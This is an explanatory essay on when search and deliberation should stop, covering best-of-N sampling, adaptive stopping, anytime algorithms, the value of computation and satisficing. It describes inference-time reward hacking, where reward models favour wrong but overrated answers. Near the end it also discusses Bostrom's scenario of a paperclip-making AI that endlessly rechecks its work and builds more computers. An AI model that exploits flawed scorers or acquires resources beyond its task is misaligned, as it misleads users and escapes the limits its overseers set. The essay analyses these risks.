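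The problem fits better when offers expire, as when an agent is buying a ticket and the price may be gone by the next query. Even then, an agent that knows the usual range of prices can do better with a reservation value that falls as the deadline approaches. If drafts in the earlier example expired, the agent should hold out for about 0.8 when many draws remain, 0.60 when two remain, and 0.48 when one remains.

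### Treating each generation as a box

Developers often use a fixed plan called best-of-N. The program draws N answers to a prompt, and a reward model, trained to score answers roughly as people would, picks the best. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) replaces the fixed N with Weitzman's rule. Each answer is a box, generating the answer opens the box at a cost, and the answer's score is the reward inside. The boxes are alike before they are opened because the answers all come from the same model and prompt, so the agent needs only one reservation value.

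To compute it, the agent needs the distribution of scores, which it doesn't know. After a minimum number of answers, the method takes the scores above the median, exponentiates them and fits an exponential curve to them. It then calculates a range of plausible curves and uses an optimistic one to estimate what another draw is worth. The range is wide early on, so the method tends to keep sampling, and it becomes more likely to stop as the range narrows. Kalayci and colleagues prove a limit on how much the agent can lose by having to learn the distribution when the scores are exponential, but the limit is loose, and their experiments are better evidence.

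Scores also differ between prompts. A score that is excellent for one prompt may be mediocre for another, so a single threshold wouldn't work. The method therefore compares each score v with κ, an estimate of the 99th-percentile score for the same prompt, and converts it into an acceptance rate:

min{1, 2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ)}

The fraction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. An answer that scores κ or higher gets a rate of 1, one that scores a point below κ gets 0.54, and one that scores two points below gets 0.24. The user then supplies only one number, the cost of an answer as a fraction of the value of an acceptable answer.

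Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. At four costs, the method's net payoff was close to or above that of the best fixed number of answers, which a developer would have to find by trial and error. When the adaptive method and the fixed one used the same average number of answers, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring answer about half the time on small budgets and just over 54 percent of the time on budgets above 100 answers.

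The clearest savings appeared when the user set a target acceptance rate. The adaptive method matched the quality of best-of-N with 15 to 35 percent fewer answers. In the full results, the saving was roughly 10 percent for a target of 0.70 and 30 percent for targets of 0.90 and above. It shrank again near a target of 1, where the method often used every answer available. In the draft example, a fixed plan would need nine draws to match the adaptive agent's average quality of 0.9, so adapting saves 44 percent of the draws. That agent knows the distribution from the start, while the adaptive method tested here has to use answers to learn it.

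Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, take a Bayesian approach. Their method assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, draws three answers to get started, and stops when the expected gain from continuing is no more than the cost. On competition mathematics, with a limit of 32 answers, it did nearly as well as always drawing 32:

| Model | Accuracy with 32 answers | Accuracy with adaptive stopping | Average answers drawn |
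|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The savings of up to 84 percent are much larger than those Kalayci and colleagues report, but they are measured against a baseline that is easier to beat. A developer could also have saved a lot by choosing a smaller fixed number of samples and accepting slightly lower accuracy. Kalayci and colleagues compare against the fixed number that gives the same quality, which is a fairer measure of the benefit of adapting the number of samples.

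### Unknown distributions, shared failures and uncertain prices

The right number of draws depends heavily on how common exceptional results are, which is hard to learn from a few samples. If draft qualities followed an exponential distribution with the same average of 0.5, very good drafts would be rare but could be far above average. At 0.02 per draw, the agent should take 25 draws on average instead of five. After three or four ordinary drafts, it could hardly tell which distribution it was drawing from.

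*Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, although z changes as the agent learns. An agent that knows the distribution and has no limit on draws never returns to an earlier draft, since it stops at the first one that is good enough. An agent that is still learning may reject a draft, see several worse ones, lower z, and return to the draft it rejected.

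The assumption that tries are independent is a bigger problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27 percent per try on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. A run of failures is therefore evidence that the next try will fail. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance per try on half its problems and no chance on the rest. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen problem is 25 percent on the first try, but only about 1.5 percent on the next try after five failures. An agent that kept assuming 25 percent would go on far too long.

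Switching to another model may not help much if both tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar estimated that mixing in Gemma-7B would add five percentage points if the two models failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Weitzman's rule doesn't cover related options either. If Pandora can learn about the other boxes by opening one, the best strategy can become very complicated.

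Errors in the price matter less, at least in the simple case. If each draft costs 0.04, twice what the agent believes, it should stop at 0.72. Holding out for 0.8 gives it a net value of 0.70 instead of 0.72. Price matters more when choosing between models. On a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that always using the strongest model was best under some ways of pricing a sample but lost about 0.9 points under others. Choosing the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost was best when every model charged the same per token, but lost at least 3.3 points under the other prices.

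### When the score is wrong

So far we have assumed that the agent can see how good each result is. In practice it usually sees only a score from a reward model or a test, and the result with the highest score may be overrated. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and score well, and nearly all the others are wrong and score badly, but one answer in a hundred is wrong and gets the top score. Best-of-N is then right about 93 percent of the time with six draws but only 37 percent of the time with a hundred, because a hundred draws will probably include an overrated answer.

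In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the same rise and fall with a real reward model and a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. A reward model is most reliable on typical answers, and more draws produce more unusual ones. The reward model ranked a long, step-by-step but wrong solution to one problem near the top of a thousand answers, and a short, correct answer to another problem near the bottom.

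Best-of-N doesn't always end this way. If a scorer's errors are no more extreme than the real differences in quality, more draws still help, but quality rises less than the scores do. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The paper proves that, under common conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. A developer who can measure true quality on some sample tasks can therefore look for a single best N.

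An adaptive rule can avoid this problem or make it worse, depending on its threshold. In the example with one overrated answer in a hundred, an agent that accepts the first answer with a good score needs about two draws and is right 98 percent of the time, while an agent that waits for a top score needs a hundred draws on average and always returns a wrong answer. A learned threshold is also risky, because a few overrated answers can lead the agent to conclude that excellent results are common and worth waiting for.

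Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction is poor. With 512 draws, accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score reached 11.0 percent but the penalty alone reached 22.1, so the agent would have done better there to ignore the reward model's score. Another remedy is to choose an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers a greater chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots and found only a modest improvement, and no single setting that always worked best.

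Many checks only pass or fail an answer. All passing answers then look equally good, so the agent should stop at the first one. If a is the chance that a draw is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, Iyengar shows that the probability of returning a right answer after up to N draws is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Suppose 30 percent of answers are right, and the check passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The agent succeeds 27 percent of the time with one draw and 58 percent with four, but more draws can never raise its success rate above 66 percent. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget and cost 5 to 25 percent less.

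### Higher stakes

If a good result is worth more, the agent should raise z. Multiplying the value of quality by B has the same effect on z as dividing the cost by B, so in the draft example z becomes 1 − √(2c/B). When B is 4, z rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the average number of draws from five to ten. When B is 100, z is 0.98 and the agent takes 50 draws on average. The number of draws grows only with the square root of B here because no draft can be better than 1. If quality followed an exponential distribution, the number of draws would grow in direct proportion to B.

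This reasoning assumes that the agent can recognize a better result. When the stakes are high because a wrong answer would do a lot of damage, the agent may need to make fewer attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming problems until a program passed a limited set of tests, then checked it against a fuller set. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a faulty one that passed the limited tests as a loss of up to 8. Even when they treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it was zero for weak models when errors were heavily penalized.

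A program that passes its tests after many failed attempts is less likely to be correct than one that passes early, because late passes tend to come from harder problems. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, a model is right 50 percent of the time on easy tasks and 1 percent of the time on hard ones, and 2 percent of wrong programs pass the tests. A program that passes on the first try is then correct about 95 percent of the time, but one that passes after ten failures is correct only about 35 percent of the time. If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should hand over a passing program only when it is at least 80 percent likely to be correct. The agent should therefore give up well before the eleventh try.

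When errors are expensive, money is therefore often better spent on a stronger check than on more attempts. Asking several judges the same question may not be enough. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges, and a majority vote over nine judge calls barely changed the success rate. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same vote raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 draws. Before relying on a panel of judges for important work, a developer should test it on answers known to be wrong and see how many the majority accepts.

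## Anytime algorithms and the value of thinking further

An agent with nothing left to look up and no new drafts to compare can still keep thinking. It can recheck a proof, compare two repair plans in more detail, or look for a shorter delivery route on a map it already has. This brings in no new facts, since the map already determines the shortest route, but the agent doesn't know that route until it computes it. Thinking further is therefore a lot like taking another sample. It takes time, its result is uncertain beforehand, and it is useful only if it leads to a better decision.

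### Programs that can stop at any moment

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm". Its example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so objects come into view at irregular intervals. The robot has to respond before each object reaches the end of the belt, because even a correct answer is worthless after that. Within that limit, the longer it analyzes an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly.

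A program that needs a fixed time to run will sometimes have no answer ready when a robot must act. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever the robot interrupts it, and the answers tend to improve with time. The robot can also pause the algorithm and resume it later with almost no overhead. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, posed the same problem as a tradeoff between the benefit of more computation and the loss from acting on a partial result.

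To decide how long to run such a program, an agent needs the program's performance profile, a curve of expected quality against time. Dean and Boddy describe several shapes. Quality may stay at zero until the answer is complete and then jump, it may rise linearly to a ceiling, or it may show diminishing returns, with each second adding less than the one before.

### A stated target against a price

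Suppose a program has diminishing returns, with a quality after t seconds of

q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10)

and each second costs 0.02, in the same units as quality. The agent should stop when another second adds no more than it costs. The curve's slope is exp(−t/10)/10, which equals 0.02 when t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 seconds. Quality is then 0.80, the time has cost 0.32, and the net value is 0.48. The exact moment hardly matters. An agent that stops at 12 or 21 seconds still gets about 0.46, which is lucky, since working out when to stop takes time too.

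Now suppose the user has asked for a quality of 0.90. The agent needs about 23 seconds to reach it and ends with a net value of 0.44. The last seven seconds cost 0.14 and add only 0.10. How much the target costs the user depends on the price of time:

| Cost per second | Best stopping time | Quality at that time | Net value | Net value if the agent must reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9 seconds | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
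| 0.02 | 16 seconds | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 23 seconds | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.005 | 30 seconds | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

A target of 0.90 is exactly right for a user who loses 0.01 in value for each second of waiting. For any other user, an agent that stops at that target stops too early or too late.

If a result below 0.90 is useless, the agent should use the target to decide when to stop, since stopping at 16 seconds would waste the 0.32 spent by then. The price still matters for deciding whether to start, since the work is worthwhile only if a result of 0.90 is worth more than the 0.46 it costs to reach.

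If the user picked 0.90 without knowing how long it would take, a better guide is how much quality they would give up to save a second. But agents rarely know this, and few users could tell them, whereas a user can easily name a target. The stated target therefore remains the better default, especially as the loss from following it is often small. If a second is worth 0.02, the loss is only 0.04, too little to justify interrupting the user. At 0.04 per second, however, following the target turns a gain of 0.23 into a small loss, and the agent should tell the user early on that the final improvement will take a long time for the quality it adds.

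An agent may also have other work that could use its time. If the conveyor-belt robot has several objects in view and its analysis has diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy show that it should give each moment to the object where that moment adds the most value. Suppose it has 40 seconds for two objects with the profile above, and classifying one correctly is worth three times as much as classifying the other. It should spend about 25.5 seconds on the more valuable object and 14.5 on the other. Another second on either would then add about 0.023 in value, so the robot gives up about that much for each second it spends elsewhere. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveys the harder case in which several anytime algorithms work together in one system.

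### When a computation can pay for itself

A performance profile treats thinking as one continuous process. Often, though, an agent can choose what to think about, and some thoughts are much more useful than others. In work published around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed judging each computation by its effect on the agent's choice of action. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the estimated values of the options now, and μ₁′, μ₂′ and so on are the estimates after the computation, the value of a single computation is

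E[max(μ₁′, μ₂′, …)] − max(μ₁, μ₂, …) − cost

The first term is what the agent expects to get if it computes and then takes the option that looks best. The second is what it expects if it acts immediately.

Suppose an agent can either patch a faulty program or rewrite it. The patch is worth 60 dollars. The rewrite is worth either 20 or 80 dollars, with equal probability. Its average value is 50, so the agent currently prefers the patch. A closer analysis would reveal the rewrite's true value. Half the time, the agent would learn that the rewrite is worth 80 and gain 20 dollars by switching. Otherwise it would keep the patch and gain nothing. The analysis is therefore worth 10 dollars on average, and the agent should do it if it costs less than that.

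If the rewrite were worth either 45 or 55, the average would be the same, but the analysis would be worth nothing because the agent would choose the patch whatever it found. An agent that keeps working because it is still uncertain can waste a lot of effort on analysis that wouldn't change its choice.

The best order of computations can depend on the agent's other options. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and learning the true value of either one reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. If the only fallback is worth 0, the agent should start by examining the first option. If the fallback is worth 1, it should start with the second. No fixed score for each option, like Weitzman's reservation values for closed boxes, can produce both orders. Such scores fail here because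 the agent, unlike Weitzman's searcher, can choose an option it has never examined.

### Looking one step ahead

The formula above values a computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. The full definition, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) takes from Russell and Wefald, assumes that the agent continues in the best possible way and subtracts a penalty for each computation it goes on to perform. This is usually too hard to calculate, because the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations it might perform. A common shortcut is to look one step ahead and stop if no single computation would bring a benefit greater than its penalty.

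The shortcut fails when two computations together could change the choice but neither could alone. Suppose the patch is still worth 60 dollars and the rewrite is worth 50 on average, but the rewrite's value now depends on two separate questions, such as whether the old tests will still work and whether a library is fast enough. Each answer is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by 9 dollars, and finding each one costs 50 cents of computation.

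After one answer, the rewrite is worth at most 59 dollars, so the agent would still choose the patch. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore sees a cost of 50 cents and no benefit, and stops. But if both answers are favorable, the rewrite is worth 68 dollars. The agent should therefore investigate one question and continue to the other only if the first answer is favorable. It gains 8 dollars over the patch a quarter of the time, or 2 dollars on average, and spends 75 cents on average. The full plan is worth 1.25 dollars more than stopping immediately, as the one-step agent does.

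Hay and colleagues prove that an agent using the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever the rule favors another computation, the best possible policy does too. They also prove that stopping is right if the rule would favor stopping in every situation the agent could reach from its current one.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to choose among 25 options with unknown success rates. When the agent used the one-step rule, reducing the penalty for each simulation soon stopped helping, because the agent quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. The best rule tested considers any number of further simulations, but of only one option at a time. This is much easier to calculate than a full plan and avoids most of the early stopping.

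An agent can calculate a limit on how much to think without first working out the best plan. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the rewrite example, knowing both answers for free would be worth 2 dollars and each computation costs 50 cents, so the limit is four computations on average, while the best plan averages 1.5.

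This limit applies to the average, and a single run can exceed it. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the second option, but each simulation lowers its utility by 0.005, where a success adds 1. It should continue until successes and failures differ by two, which is Wald's test again. That takes 3.6 simulations on average, but in about one run in 650 the simulations lower utility by more than knowing the true rate would raise it on average. The agent was still right to continue in those runs, because at each point the next simulation was worth running and the earlier ones could not be undone.

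Hay and colleagues also tested these ideas in Go, on a small 9-by-9 board. Go programs at the time chose moves by simulating many random continuations. The researchers changed one such program so that it picked simulations by their estimated value, stopped when no simulation seemed valuable enough, and saved the unused ones for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the original version. The advantage was smaller when the budget was very small, because stopping early led to poor moves, and when it was very large, because the saved simulations added little to later moves.

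### Watching progress during a run

An agent can set its stopping time in advance from a performance profile, or it can monitor its progress and decide as it goes. Monitoring can do much better even when the profile is accurate. Suppose the agent finds the answer to each task all at once, with a constant chance of about 10 percent per second. Averaged over many tasks, the share solved after t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/10), the same curve as before. If the agent always runs for 16 seconds, it gets the same net value of 0.48. If it can recognize the answer and stop when it appears, it solves every task, taking 10 seconds on average, and gets 0.80.

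Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, replace the ordinary profile with one that depends on progress. For each level of quality q the program has reached, it gives the probability of each quality q′ after one more time step. If U(q, t) is the value of handing over a result of quality q at time t, the value of being in that position is

V(q, t) = max{U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q) V(q′, t + 1)}

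The agent stops if the value of stopping now is at least as large as the expected value of continuing. A developer can use backward induction to calculate the right decision for every combination of time and quality before the program runs, so the agent only has to look it up. Because the value of continuing takes later decisions into account, the agent won't stop just because the next step looks useless.

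Hansen and Zilberstein also show when the simpler one-step rule is good enough. If the expected gain from another step never rises as quality improves, and the penalty for using more time never falls, a step that isn't worthwhile now won't become worthwhile later. Some programs don't meet these conditions, such as a method they cite for estimating probabilities. Its estimates are expected to improve little at first and substantially later, so an agent looking one step ahead would stop before the larger gains.

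Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, measured how much such early stopping costs. Their program looked for short routes through 50 to 90 cities, and a monitor checked it about every tenth of a second. One kind of monitor used a profile compiled from earlier problems. The other fitted a curve to the current run and extended it into the future. The losses below are relative to the value of stopping at the best moment:

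| | Profile from earlier problems | Curve fitted during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking one step ahead | 34–57% | 14–37% |
| Looking further ahead | 1.8–3.7% | 1.1–1.6% |

Looking further ahead mattered far more than the source of the prediction, but this depends on the program. A program that planned a robot's paths around obstacles in an office had diminishing returns, and with the fitted curve the one-step rule scored 86 and the longer view 88. The compiled profile did much worse there, scoring 44 with the one-step rule and 79 with the longer view, because runs differed too much from the average.

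All these methods require the agent to know how good its current result is, which can be hard. A 250-kilometer route might be the best possible on one map but poor on another where the best is 100 kilometers. Hansen and Zilberstein note that an agent can sometimes calculate how far, at most, its result is from the best one and use that instead. Svegliato and colleagues similarly compared each of their routes with a length that no route could beat.

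### People as economical thinkers

Psychologists have used the same theory to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose in *Resource-rational analysis* that the mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. To apply the idea, a researcher describes the problem a person is solving and makes assumptions about what the mind can compute and how much time and effort that takes. The researcher then works out the best strategy within those limits and compares it with what people do. Some apparent biases may then turn out to be reasonable shortcuts. Lieder (2020) traces the definition of rationality behind this approach to work in artificial intelligence on programs with limited resources.

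In a 2004 experiment, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let people sample two unknown gambles as often as they liked before choosing one to play for a real payoff. The median participant stopped after only 15 draws, or about seven from each gamble. Deciding whether to draw again involves the same trade-off as deciding whether to think further, and draws are much easier to count than thoughts.

Stopping after seven draws can be sensible. Suppose each of two gambles pays a fixed prize with an unknown probability, and every probability is equally likely. Then n draws from each gamble provide n/(n + 1) of the benefit of knowing both probabilities exactly. Seven draws provide 88 percent of it and 14 provide only 93 percent, so even a little extra time or boredom could justify stopping.

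Small samples work less well for rare events. If a gamble pays a large prize 10 percent of the time, someone who draws from it seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the prize. The participants tended to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less than they should. A resource-rational account could treat this as a drawback of a strategy that usually works. But if researchers can decide how heavily to weigh the time and effort of thinking after seeing the results, they can make almost any behavior look optimal. The theory is more convincing when they measure that weight separately, or when it predicts how behavior will change if thinking takes more time or effort.

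### What carries over to language models

Russell and Wefald's central idea applies to a language model with little change. Before running another check, an agent can ask which result would make it do something different. If it can't think of one, it should stop. The limit based on perfect information is also useful, because it requires only a rough idea of the stakes. If choosing the wrong one of two plans would cost at most 5 dollars, the agent shouldn't plan to spend 20 dollars comparing them.

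Performance profiles are harder to transfer because the curve varies a lot between tasks, and developers don't know it in advance for a new one. According to Svegliato and colleagues, compiling a profile often takes more than a thousand solved problems, and any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system requires a new profile. A developer who switches to a new model would therefore have to compile another, and an average over many programming tasks would still be a poor guide to one particular bug. Fitting a curve during the run avoids these problems when the agent can measure its progress, as when it is making a program faster. It helps little with an essay, or with a bug that stays unexplained until the agent finds the cause. An agent that looks only one step ahead may give up on such a bug just before the useful step.

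A language model also isn't automatically an anytime algorithm. If the harness interrupts its reasoning, the model may not have an answer yet, and an agent that stops halfway through an edit may leave a program that doesn't run. Developers can fix much of this by having the agent save each working version and return the last one when time runs out.

A more basic difference is that a model's answers can get worse with further thought. In Russell and Wefald's theory, a computation can waste time but can't be expected to make the decision worse, since the agent's estimates are assumed to be sound and it can always keep its original choice. A language model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a round of checking corrects a quarter of a model's wrong answers but makes a tenth of its right answers wrong. If half the answers were right before checking, accuracy rises to 57.5 percent.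 If 80 percent were right, it falls to 77 percent. When initial accuracy is above about 71 percent, the model should skip this kind of check even if it takes no time or compute.

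## Satisficing, and whether a limited goal makes an agent stop

An agent can use the stopping rules for searching and thinking only if it has some idea of what another step will bring and what resources it will take. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that people often know neither. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed that they settle on a standard, look at their options one at a time and take the first that meets it. A year later he named this satisficing, in a paper about how a simple organism with very limited mental abilities could keep itself fed this way. Philosophers and AI researchers have found several ways in which an artificial agent that satisfices might fail to stop when it has enough.

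### Aspiration levels

Simon took the term "aspiration level" from psychology for the standard an option has to meet. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller takes the first that meets this price, without estimating the chance of a better one. In another, a chess player looks for a clearly winning position and then for a move that leads to one whatever the opponent does. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side would allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100. A player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it and doesn't look for a second one.

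An agent can set a separate aspiration level for each quality of an option. When repairing a program, it might look for a repair that passes the tests, runs in under a second and adds no new library. It then doesn't have to decide how much speed it would give up to avoid adding a library.

Aspiration levels change with experience, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A more persistent searcher may instead keep the same level and look for new kinds of options. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce Simon's basic model to three steps: set a level, search until an option meets it, and if none does within a fixed period, change the level and search again.

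Artinger and Gigerenzer had found almost exactly this procedure in an earlier study of the online used-car market. Nearly all dealers set a high price, held it for a fixed time, then lowered it, usually by a set amount, and repeated this until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at one dealership could have different prices because one had been there longer. Dealers in areas with many competitors lowered their prices sooner, which makes sense because an unsold car there is earlier evidence that the price is too high.

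Such a rule can do nearly as well as an optimal one. In the earlier example, an agent's drafts range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and each one takes 0.02 off its final score. If the agent knows all this, it can score 0.80 on average. If it knows only that 1 is the highest possible quality, it can demand 0.95 after the first draft, 0.90 after the second and so on, and stop when its best draft so far meets the current level. It then writes 4.2 drafts on average and scores about 0.78.

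This is partly because a step of 0.05 happens to suit the cost. If each draft cost 0.1, the agent would net 0.44 with the same rule and 0.55 with the best rule. If each cost 0.001, it would net 0.86 and 0.96. Still, lowering the level protects the agent from a much worse mistake. An agent that demanded 0.99 and never lowered its level would write a hundred drafts on average, at a total cost of 2, for a result worth just under 1.

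### Satisficing as optimizing with search costs

Many economists were unconvinced that Simon had found an alternative to optimizing. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon named Milton Friedman among those who had placed this kind of theory outside economics. Others responded more constructively by adding search costs to the standard theory, as George Stigler did in 1961. If searching takes enough time or money, a person who takes the first good option may be acting optimally. Later economists showed that the optimal rule often has the form Simon described, with the reservation value as the aspiration level.

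As Artinger and colleagues point out, Simon had already worked out an optimal rule for the house seller in the appendix to his 1955 paper. Each day, the seller should accept any offer above the price they could expect to get by waiting and choosing well from then on. But Simon added that the seller would need nearly complete information about the offers on all later days. A seller without it would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

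Simon and his critics are both right, but about different problems. Artinger and colleagues separate decisions under risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen. Under risk, the best threshold can be calculated, and a satisficer who picks another one will usually do worse. Under uncertainty, no optimal rule can be calculated, and the only way to find out whether a simple rule beats a complicated one is to try both on new cases. Chess has fixed rules and a complete set of possible moves, but in practice it belongs with the uncertain problems because the best move is too hard to compute.

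An agent sampling from a million records to estimate what share are faulty is close to the first situation, since it can use statistics to calculate how much another record is likely to improve its estimate. An agent looking for the cause of an unfamiliar software fault is in the second, because it can't assign sensible probabilities to causes it hasn't thought of. It could satisfice, for instance by accepting the first explanation that accounts for every symptom and correctly predicts the result of one new test.

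Until conditions change, an observer who sees an agent stop at a quality of 0.8 can't tell whether somebody calculated that number or guessed it. Colin Camerer and colleagues suggested in 1997 that taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount that day. If so, they stop earliest on the busiest days, when another hour would pay best. A driver who calculated a threshold from the going rate would stay out longer on those days.

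### The regress argument

Working out the best threshold also takes effort. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, explains the difficulty with the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could pick an amount immediately, choose a method for working it out, or spend time comparing methods. Comparing methods is itself something they could do in several ways. As an argument against optimizing, this becomes:

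1. To optimize, an agent has to decide how long to search before it chooses.
2. That decision takes effort, so the agent has to decide how long to spend on it.
3. The same is true of every further decision about how long to spend.
4. No agent can complete an endless series of decisions.
5. So the agent must at some point accept a stopping point that it did not optimize.

The argument is sound for an agent that must justify every choice by calculation. But a stopping point can be the best available even if the agent never calculated it, since the agent may be following a good rule that a developer wrote into the harness. The developer also had to stop thinking about the rule at some point, but could spread that effort over thousands of runs.

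Thorstad defends a similar separation between acting well and deliberating well. On this view, an act is rational if no other available act has a higher expected value, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way does better after accounting for the time and effort it takes. Neither judgement depends on whether the person first thought about how to deliberate.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that satisficing ends the regress because, at some level, the agent decides that it has deliberated enough and acts. Thorstad replies that satisficing can't do this by itself. A satisficer needs an aspiration level, a way of adjusting it and an order in which to examine the options, and it could deliberate about all of these. Acting without further thought also doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result.

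Other theorists have tried to find mathematically the decision that the endless series converges to. This sometimes works, but in 2000 Philippe Mongin found that his model had a solution only if the agent took the same action whatever it learned, which is rarely sensible. Thorstad also doubts that such a series has much to do with the problems limited agents face.

In practice the regress matters little, because each level can add less value than the one below. In the earlier example of a program with diminishing returns, stopping several seconds too early or too late lost only about 0.02 in value. The agent shouldn't spend more than that on perfecting the stopping time, and it should spend almost nothing on deciding how much to spend. Thorstad likewise argues that the resources required rise quickly from level to level, while the benefits soon shrink.

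### Turning down a free improvement

Simon's satisficer accepts less than the best because finding the best would be difficult. The philosopher Michael Slote went further in 1984, arguing that an act can be right because it is good enough, even if the person knows a better one is available. He imagined a woman who lists her house at a particular price because it is good enough for her, although she could get more without extra delay or uncertainty.

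Critics, including Philip Pettit, object that the seller in Slote's example has no reason to refuse the extra money. Thorstad suspects that the example seems plausible only because it is hard to imagine a higher price with no drawbacks. A buyer might hesitate, or greedy relatives might ask for a share. Without such drawbacks, she could take the money and give it to charity if she didn't want it.

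The case for settling for less is more persuasive when a shopper takes a decent vinegar from a full shelf instead of comparing bottles for half an hour. But in this case, the shopper would have to spend that time to find the best bottle. Thorstad therefore accepts satisficing as a way to make decisions but rejects it as a standard for judging the result. Suppose someone wants a hotel room under 150 dollars, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. They may reject an excellent room for 100 dollars because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one at the top of their price range. Their method was reasonable even though it got them the worse room.

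An agent should treat search and choice differently. If it has one program that passes the tests, it may be right not to write another. If it already has two and one is clearly better, it should hand over the better one, because having a good enough program is only a reason to stop searching.

The critics seem right about the house, but their principle causes trouble for an agent that can always find another small improvement without giving anything up, because the agent will never stop if it never turns one down.

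### A million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such an agent in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep working after it has made them. People had suggested that it would stop, unlike an AI told to make as many as possible, which might use up the world's resources. But the AI can't be completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, some paperclips may not meet the specification, or its memory may be wrong. If it wants to maximize the probability of success, it should count them again, then inspect each one, and eventually build more computers to look for mistakes it hasn't thought of. Asking for any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help, since the AI can't be certain about that either.

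Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of having made a mistake when it finishes, each recount cuts the remaining chance to a tenth of what it was, and success is worth 10,000 dollars. The first recount adds nine percentage points to the probability of success, so it is worth 900 dollars. The second is worth 90 dollars, the third 9 dollars and the fourth 90 cents. The value never reaches zero, so if recounts cost nothing, the AI always has a reason to do another.

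For this conclusion to hold, the AI must be uncertain and another check must be able to help. If the AI has a single counting machine that always misses the same bent paperclip, running it again won't help. Bostrom can answer that a powerful AI would build a different machine, but a weaker agent may not be able to. The AI must also have nothing better to do, since an agent with a second task would lose something by recounting forever. Finally, checking must have no downside. In an earlier version about 32 paperclips, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom included the condition that acquiring more resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

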